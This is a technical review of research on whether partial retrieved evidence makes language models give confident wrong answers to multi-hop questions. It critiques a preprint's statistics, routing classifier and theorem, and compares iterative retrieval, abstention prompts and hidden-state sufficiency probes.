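| Supplied facts | Confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Error rate among answers |
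|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 14% | 8% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 12% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 54% | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 95% | 71% | 4% | 5% |

Wrong answers become more common when the model is given one fact, then less common as it gets more, much as anchored confabulation predicts. Yet the model is never overconfident, and its answers become more reliable with every fact. It gives more wrong answers at first only because it answers more questions. So a rise in wrong answers alone wouldn't show that a fact had misled the model.

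The rise also depends on how cautious the model is. In their prompt, Kumaran and colleagues warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". If the threshold were 30% instead of 77%, adding the first fact would reduce wrong answers from 37% to 33%. Lathkar's standard prompt didn't mention declining to answer, so Sonnet's threshold may well have been lower there.

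### Training that rewards guessing

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, which rewards plausible guesses. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays. The next word is likely to be a sport, so the model will name one even if it knows nothing about him. When the researchers had Haiku continue the sentence outside its usual chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". Later training teaches the model to decline such questions when it acts as an assistant.

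Whether that later training rewards guessing depends on how it scores answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, an answer earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Answering is therefore better than declining when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess that might be right is worth making. If they lose 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

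Training without a penalty for wrong answers could explain why models answer when evidence is insufficient. It doesn't explain why adding one fact would make them answer more often, because a model trained this way would already answer at every level of evidence.

A model may commit to an answer on partial evidence because its training in when to decline was uneven. It could learn to decline when a name is unfamiliar, but get little practice with questions where it recognises the names and lacks one link. It would then decline the Giles question when given no facts and guess once it had "Belfast". This explanation is speculative, but Sato and colleagues' models learned to decline after training on chains with a missing fact, which suggests that the gap is fixable.

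### Watching the model as facts are added

None of the internal studies above examined a model as bridge facts were added to its prompt one at a time. The closest is *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), which added worked examples instead. Each example pairs a place with the capital of its country, such as Lausanne and Bern, without naming the country. As the number of examples grew, the model relied more on first working out the country and then its capital. This shows that added context can strengthen a multi-step process, but the examples taught the model what the task was and didn't supply missing facts.

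An experimenter could apply the same methods to an open model, giving it zero, one or two bridge facts for questions that it answers confidently but wrongly only when given one. If the model is completing the chain from memory, the wrong next step, such as "Ireland", should be easier to detect in its hidden states when the prompt includes "Belfast", and suppressing that step should change the answer. If recognition is responsible, the "can't answer" signal should weaken instead, and restoring it should make the model decline to answer.

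## How do retrieval systems meet the problem, and what reduces it?

Systems that search one step at a time often work from incomplete evidence, so anchored confabulation could be a serious problem for them. But Lathkar's direct test didn't find the predicted effect, and in an independent study, models did better with step-by-step search than when they got all the evidence at once. Prompts, routing and readings of a model's hidden states can reduce unsupported answers or improve accuracy, but nobody has shown that any of them reduces confident errors caused by one added fact.

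### Searching one step at a time

Step-by-step retrieval lets the model use what it has found to decide what to look for next, which a single search can't do. IRCoT (2023), by the researchers who built MuSiQue, alternates between reasoning and searching. On the Billy Giles question, it might go like this:

1. Software searches with the original question and finds a biography of Giles.
2. The model writes one reasoning step, "Giles died in Belfast."
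3. Software searches with that sentence and finds an article on Belfast.
4. The model writes the next step, and the cycle continues until it reaches an answer.

FLARE (2023), by Jiang, Xu and colleagues, searches only when the model's confidence appears low. As the model writes, FLARE runs another search if the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens fall below a threshold. This requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

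Lathkar predicts that both systems run into trouble at their first step on three-hop questions, when they have one of the three facts. The proposed threshold formula puts the peak at that point. If the model confidently writes "Belfast is in Ireland", the next search will be about Ireland and will find plenty of evidence for the euro.

That could happen, but a system in the middle of a search, such as IRCoT, can keep looking, whereas Sonnet had to give a final answer with one fact in the supplied-facts experiment. The first search may also fail to find the first fact. And the condition with no supplied facts already included five retrieved passages, so it isn't clear that one search should count as one supplied fact.

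### The prediction failed its direct test

Lathkar ran IRCoT on the 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions and calculated PHC after each round of searching. GPT-4o wrote the answers and the smaller GPT-4o mini wrote the reasoning steps.

| Extra rounds | PHC | p-value for PHC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.575 | 0.042 |
| 1 (predicted peak) | 0.557 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.736 |

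PHC fell slightly where it was expected to rise. The first three values are within 0.02 of each other, less than half a standard error, so the test shows neither a rise nor a fall across them. The drop by the third round is about 2.2 standard errors if the values are correlated at 0.5, so further searching may have reduced inversion.

Lathkar acknowledges that the peak was "not confirmed" but suggests that it would appear in a more capable model, such as Sonnet. This argument is weak because GPT-4o nearly matched Sonnet's Arena score and had a much higher average F1 with plain retrieval. The preprint doesn't repeat the test with Sonnet, which would be the obvious next step.

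Instead, it offers an F1 comparison between a version of IRCoT with two search steps (0.192) and the plain system (0.195). In places, the preprint describes 0.192 as a result on three-hop MuSiQue questions, but its full table shows that this is the average across all four benchmarks:

| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.392 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.233 | 0.195 |
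| IRCoT | 0.260 | 0.060 | 0.222 | 0.227 | 0.192 |

IRCoT did worse on MuSiQue, by 0.023, but it lost far more on HotpotQA, whose two-hop questions aren't supposed to have a peak after the first fact. Anchoring therefore probably didn't cause the HotpotQA loss, and whatever did could also have hurt IRCoT on MuSiQue.

Lathkar gives a more ordinary explanation elsewhere in the preprint. The searches covered only about 5,000 to 7,000 chunks of text per benchmark, so later searches often returned the same chunks as earlier ones. Lathkar says the original IRCoT work searched more than 21 million passages. The models also differed, since Claude Haiku wrote IRCoT's reasoning steps and Sonnet wrote only the final answer. Even a large drop in F1 wouldn't show that the errors were confident, because F1 doesn't measure confidence.

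### Step-by-step search can beat complete evidence

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of step-by-step search. Eleven models answered 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops under three conditions: with no evidence, with all the paragraphs needed to answer and no distracting text, and with evidence they had to search for themselves.

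The search system ran up to five searches. After each one, the model either answered or wrote down what it had established so far and what to search for next. It received the ten newest passages and up to two from each earlier search. Another language model graded the answers, accepting different names for the same chemical.

| Model | No evidence | All evidence at once | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
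| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% |
| Average of all eleven | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% |

All eleven models did best with step-by-step search. This is surprising because another condition gave them exactly the right paragraphs, and even a four-hop question needed only about 750 tokens of text.

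Much of the advantage of step-by-step search came from having room to reason. When given all the evidence at once, GPT-4o wrote only about 10 tokens per answer, compared with 449 during step-by-step search. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models all the evidence and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, 85% of the way to its score with search. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up about 80% of the difference. Searching in stages was still slightly better, but letting a model write out its reasoning on multi-hop questions matters more. Lathkar's standard prompt asked for concise answers instead.

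These results also count against Lathkar's advice to retrieve either everything needed on the first pass or nothing, which rests on the claim that "partial retrieval is the worst operating point". Astaraki and colleagues looked separately at the questions each model had got wrong without evidence. The models answered 49.2% of these correctly when the searches missed at least one necessary hop, compared with 77.9% when the searches missed none. Incomplete evidence was therefore much better than no evidence for these questions.

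That comparison doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, so partial evidence could still have made wrong answers more common. The study's audit of when models stopped searching addresses this question more directly. The audit counted a model as overconfident if the model made fewer searches than the question had hops and its evidence was inadequate. Evidence was inadequate if the searches covered less than 80% of the hops, or if the passages supported less than 60% of the sentences in the model's notes.

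| Stopping decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stopped too early (overconfident) | 61.5% |
| Searched longer than necessary | 73.2% |
| Stopped at the right time | 74.2% |

Answers were wrong more often when models stopped early, but most of the early answers were still right. Several models also stopped early more often on longer chains, with GPT-5 the worst. This pattern is partly due to how overconfidence was defined. A model could never count as overconfident on a one-hop question because the first search was compulsory, but it could stop too early at any of three points on a four-hop question. The audit didn't examine how confident the answers sounded.

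Astaraki and colleagues found an error that closely resembles the one Lathkar predicts. The system sometimes picked a chemical similar to the right one and kept searching for it. Accuracy was 30.9% when this happened and 84.8% when it didn't. The error affected from 11.1% of questions for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large. This shows that one mistake can spoil later searches, but not that finding a correct fact caused the mistake.

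The models also didn't always keep using what they found first. In 47.2% of GPT-4o's second searches where the check applied, the query left out every key chemical from the model's notes on the first search. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as the model changing direction to correct itself, though it may sometimes have dropped the chemicals by mistake. Either way, strong anchoring should make a model more likely to carry the first entity forward.

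More searching wouldn't fix most of the remaining errors. In 87.3% of wrong answers, the searches had found the right entity or claim at some point, but the model chose something else, gave a vague answer or mixed several entities together. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at combining what they find.

### Telling the model what it lacks

An easier approach is to change the prompt. Lathkar tried adding a "calibration notice" with the number of intermediate facts the model had, the number missing, and an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it couldn't verify. In a second prompt, Lathkar asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Lathkar tested both prompts on the 160 three-hop questions, with zero to three facts supplied.

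| Model, prompt and confidence score | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, standard prompt, lexical | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4o, calibration notice, lexical | 0.560 | 0.538 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4o, rating prompt, lexical | 0.644 | 0.564 | 0.529 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o, rating prompt, stated rating | 0.730 | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.577 |

Lathkar compares the one-fact values in the top two rows, 0.656 and 0.538, and concludes that the notice reduced PHC by 0.118. But the rows come from different models, and there is no row for GPT-4o with the standard prompt, so the difference could come entirely from the change of model. In the preprint's comparison without supplied facts, GPT-4o's PHC was 0.175 lower than Sonnet's.

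Lathkar recognises the problem but argues that the comparison probably understates the effect, since GPT-4o shows less inversion to begin with. That difference would instead make the comparison overstate the effect. If GPT-4o would have had a lower PHC anyway, part of the 0.118 is due to the model rather than the notice.

The closest thing to a GPT-4o baseline is the 0.575 from the IRCoT test before any extra searching. With the calibration notice and no supplied facts, PHC was almost the same, at 0.560. Under the notice, PHC was highest with two facts. By the preprint's standard for Haiku, that would count as a peak that had moved rather than disappeared.

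The stated ratings allow a fairer comparison because GPT-4o wrote both the answers and the ratings. With one fact, PHC was 0.684 using the ratings and 0.564 using the wording of the same answers. GPT-4o's ratings predicted the escalation labels better than its wording did, which could be useful for routing.

The labels come from Sonnet's answers, and GPT-4o with plain retrieval scored nearly as well as Sonnet's graph system, so GPT-4o may have been both confident and right on many label-1 questions. The results therefore don't show that it rated its wrong answers highly. The ratings also don't peak at one fact, and PHC was still 0.577 when the prompt included the final answer.

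Even a good result for the notice would have limited practical value, because a real system has no record of how many facts a question needs or how many of them it has found. A more useful test would give the same model a general warning about missing steps, then count how many wrong answers and how many right answers the warning prevents.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) did count both for three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters). The experiment used 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gave the models five passages at a time. In the "missing" condition, the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage was edited to include a wrong answer, and the other four contained no answer.

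Setiawan compared three prompts and two methods that also ask the model to answer from memory. The table shows the results averaged over the three models and two benchmarks.

| Method | Answered: missing | Answered: misleading | Answered: good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice about declining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to decline if information is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
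| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Declines if its answer conflicts with memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Declines if a passage contradicts memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When the answer was missing, a simple instruction almost eliminated unsupported answers. These models were cautious even without it, perhaps because the output format always required them to choose between "answer" and "abstain". But with good passages, the instruction made the models decline 378 questions that they had previously answered, 45.8% of them correctly.

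The instruction was much less effective against a misleading passage. Across all five methods, 59.6% of answers in that condition repeated the planted error and only 4.3% were correct. Under these prompts, the model has to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a false passage can easily seem sufficient.

Setiawan didn't test a chain with one link removed, so these results don't show which pattern anchored confabulation would follow. A prompt like this should help if the model detects the missing link. But it may do little if the model has already written "Belfast is in Ireland" and found an article about Irish currency, because the evidence will then look complete.

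Setiawan found that checking passages against the model's memory failed when that memory agreed with the misleading passage. In anchored confabulation, the wrong link is thought to come from memory, so memory would often confirm the error. Both checks also made the models decline many questions they could answer. The first lost about half of the answers the models had got right with good passages, and the second lost 31%.

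### Sending confident answers to a second system

Lathkar's main practical proposal is to use inversion rather than remove it. Software would escalate confident answers to deep questions and still escalate unsure answers to simple ones.

Lathkar trained a classifier to make this choice. Its inputs include the plain system's confidence, the predicted number of hops and other features of the question and passages. One input multiplies confidence by the number of hops, so the classifier can treat a confident answer differently on a question with more hops. When the classifier escalates, the graph system answers the original question from scratch.

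The headline result is that this closes 81.1% of the gap between the plain system and a perfect router, which would always pick the system with the higher F1. Average F1 was 0.195 for the plain system, 0.426 with the classifier and 0.480 with perfect routing:

(0.426 − 0.195) / (0.480 − 0.195) = 81.1%

But the graph system alone had an average F1 of 0.472. Using it for every question closes 97% of the same gap:

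(0.472 − 0.195) / (0.480 − 0.195) = 97.2%

The classifier is therefore worth using only if it lowers the cost. The preprint estimates that a graph call costs about five times as much as a plain one. A router makes a plain call for every question and adds a graph call for each one it escalates, whereas a system that always uses the graph makes only graph calls. The table also gives the F1 expected from escalating questions at random.

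| Share escalated | F1, random choice | F1, unsure answers first | F1, classifier | Cost compared with always using the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.284 | 0.291 | 0.324 | 52% |
| 60% | 0.361 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 80% |
| 72% | 0.394 | 0.385 | 0.426 | 92% |
| 100%, no plain calls | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 100% |

The third row shows the 81.1% result. Routing at this setting saves 8% of the cost but lowers F1 by 0.046, which is a poor trade for most purposes. Random choice at the same rate would close 70% of the gap. If the router escalates more than 80% of questions, it costs more than always using the graph. Routing makes more sense on a tight budget, since escalating 32% of questions roughly halves the cost. These figures exclude the cost of building the graph, which both approaches incur.

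The classifier beat random choice at every rate, while the usual rule of escalating unsure answers did slightly worse than random at the two higher rates. So the classifier learned something useful, but inversion may not be the main reason. It predicted the escalation label best on HotpotQA (AUC 0.759), where Lathkar found no overall inversion. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, its AUC was 0.669, lower than the 0.702 from ranking answers by confidence alone.

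Lathkar also tried a handwritten rule that escalated confident answers to bridge questions and never escalated comparison questions. Its average F1 was 0.368, lower than the 0.385 for escalating unsure answers, partly because it sent fewer HotpotQA questions to the graph.

The claim that the classifier needs only 200 labeled questions is also misleading. Its overall AUC was 0.607 with 200 questions and 0.673 with all 1,800. The preprint describes this as 90% of the full performance, but chance is an AUC of 0.5, so 200 questions gave only 62% of the full set's improvement over chance. The F1 results come from five-fold cross-validation on the full set, with each classifier trained on about 1,440 questions.

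In Lathkar's software, the handling of escalated questions mattered more than the choice of which questions to escalate. In an earlier version, the model turned its first answer into a follow-up question for the graph. That question often covered only one hop of a longer chain, and average F1 was 0.222. Sending the original question instead, with the same routing rule, raised average F1 to 0.385. These comparisons don't measure confident errors, so they don't show whether the graph system's mistakes sound less certain than the plain system's.

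### The "post-generation dominance" theorem

Lathkar offers a theorem to support waiting for an answer before deciding whether to escalate. It uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures in bits how much one thing tells you about another. For any signal *U* based on the question *Q* and answer *A*, and any classifier *g* based only on the question, the theorem states that:

I(U(Q, A); G*) ≥ I(g(Q); G*)

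G* is the escalation label. The theorem is false as written. Suppose half of the questions have three hops and label 1, and the other half have one hop and label 0. A classifier that counts hops determines the label exactly, so it gives 1 bit of information. If *U* is 0.5 for every question and answer, it gives 0 bits, but the theorem implies that it gives at least 1.

The best possible signal based on the question and answer is at least as informative as the best one based on the question alone, because it can always ignore the answer. Lathkar's longer proof establishes only this weaker claim, and Lathkar acknowledges in an appendix that the result applies to the optimal signal.

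The short proof in the main text has two further problems. It relies on the data processing inequality, which limits how much information a signal can have but doesn't guarantee that it has any. It also assumes that, once you know the question, the retrieved passages carry no information about the label. If that were true, seeing the answer couldn't help.

Waiting for an answer makes a better router possible, but someone still has to find a signal that uses the answer well. In the preprint, features of the question predicted the label with an AUC of 0.537 and the wording of the answer with an AUC of 0.478, both averaged over the four benchmarks.

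### Reading sufficiency from hidden states

A model's hidden states may be a better signal than its wording of whether it has enough information to answer. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) average the hidden states separately for questions with sufficient and insufficient context, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. For a new question, software scores how far the hidden state points along that direction and makes the model decline to answer if the score is too low.

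This method leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike the boundary training that Sato and colleagues used. Luo and colleagues compared it with asking the model whether its context was sufficient, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights to make that judgment. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether MuSiQue contexts were sufficient, using Qwen2.5-7B. Half of the contexts were sufficient, so guessing would score 50%.

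| Method | MuSiQue, curated set | MuSiQue, full set |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 58.9% | 53.5% |
| Direction from the same set | 79.3% | 70.0% |
| Direction from SQuAD 2.0 | 76.4% | 68.7% |
| LoRA trained on the same set | 94.2% | 81.6% |
| LoRA trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 69.4% | 59.1% |

Asking the model whether a question could be answered worked well on SQuAD 2.0 (85.6%), a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, but was barely better than guessing on the full MuSiQue set. MuSiQue's unanswerable questions lack the paragraphs about a bridge entity, which is close to the situation in which anchored confabulation should occur. The hidden states evidently contained information about the missing link that the model didn't use when asked.

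The best method depends on the available data. LoRA was clearly better with labeled examples from the same dataset, but it lost most of that advantage on a new dataset, where the direction lost only a few points.

Luo and colleagues also trained a small network, the probe, to improve the answers without running the model twice. The probe adjusts the hidden states partway through the model. On a test of choosing the more plausible explanation for two observations, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.8% to 72.5%. The gain was smaller on a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.5% to 82.4%.

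The probe's changes made the sufficiency score less reliable. On HellaSwag, another reasoning benchmark, the smaller model's AUC for detecting insufficient context fell from 0.919 to 0.836. A second small network, trained to reconstruct the original hidden states, raised it to 0.888. With both networks and the direction, the smaller model answered or declined correctly about 75% of the time on the explanation test, up from 38% and within 2 points of a version that ran the model twice.

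That test has little bearing on partial evidence, because its insufficient contexts replaced both observations with unrelated text, and questions with only one observation removed still counted as answerable. The results on question answering are more relevant. The combined system beat the unmodified model in 31 of 36 settings, which covered four datasets with written answers, three model sizes and three ways of adjusting the hidden states.

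The method needs access to hidden states, so customers of a closed commercial model can't add it themselves. The probe can also lower accuracy on tasks it wasn't trained for, as it did on HellaSwag, where the smaller model's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 69.9%.

The threshold for declining is a bigger obstacle. When Luo and colleagues moved the direction to a new question-answering dataset, they set the threshold at the median score. This works because exactly half of their test questions were unanswerable. If only 100 of 1,000 questions lacked sufficient evidence, a model using the same rule would still decline about 500, including at least 400 that it had enough evidence to answer. An engineer would need to estimate how often evidence is missing before using this method.
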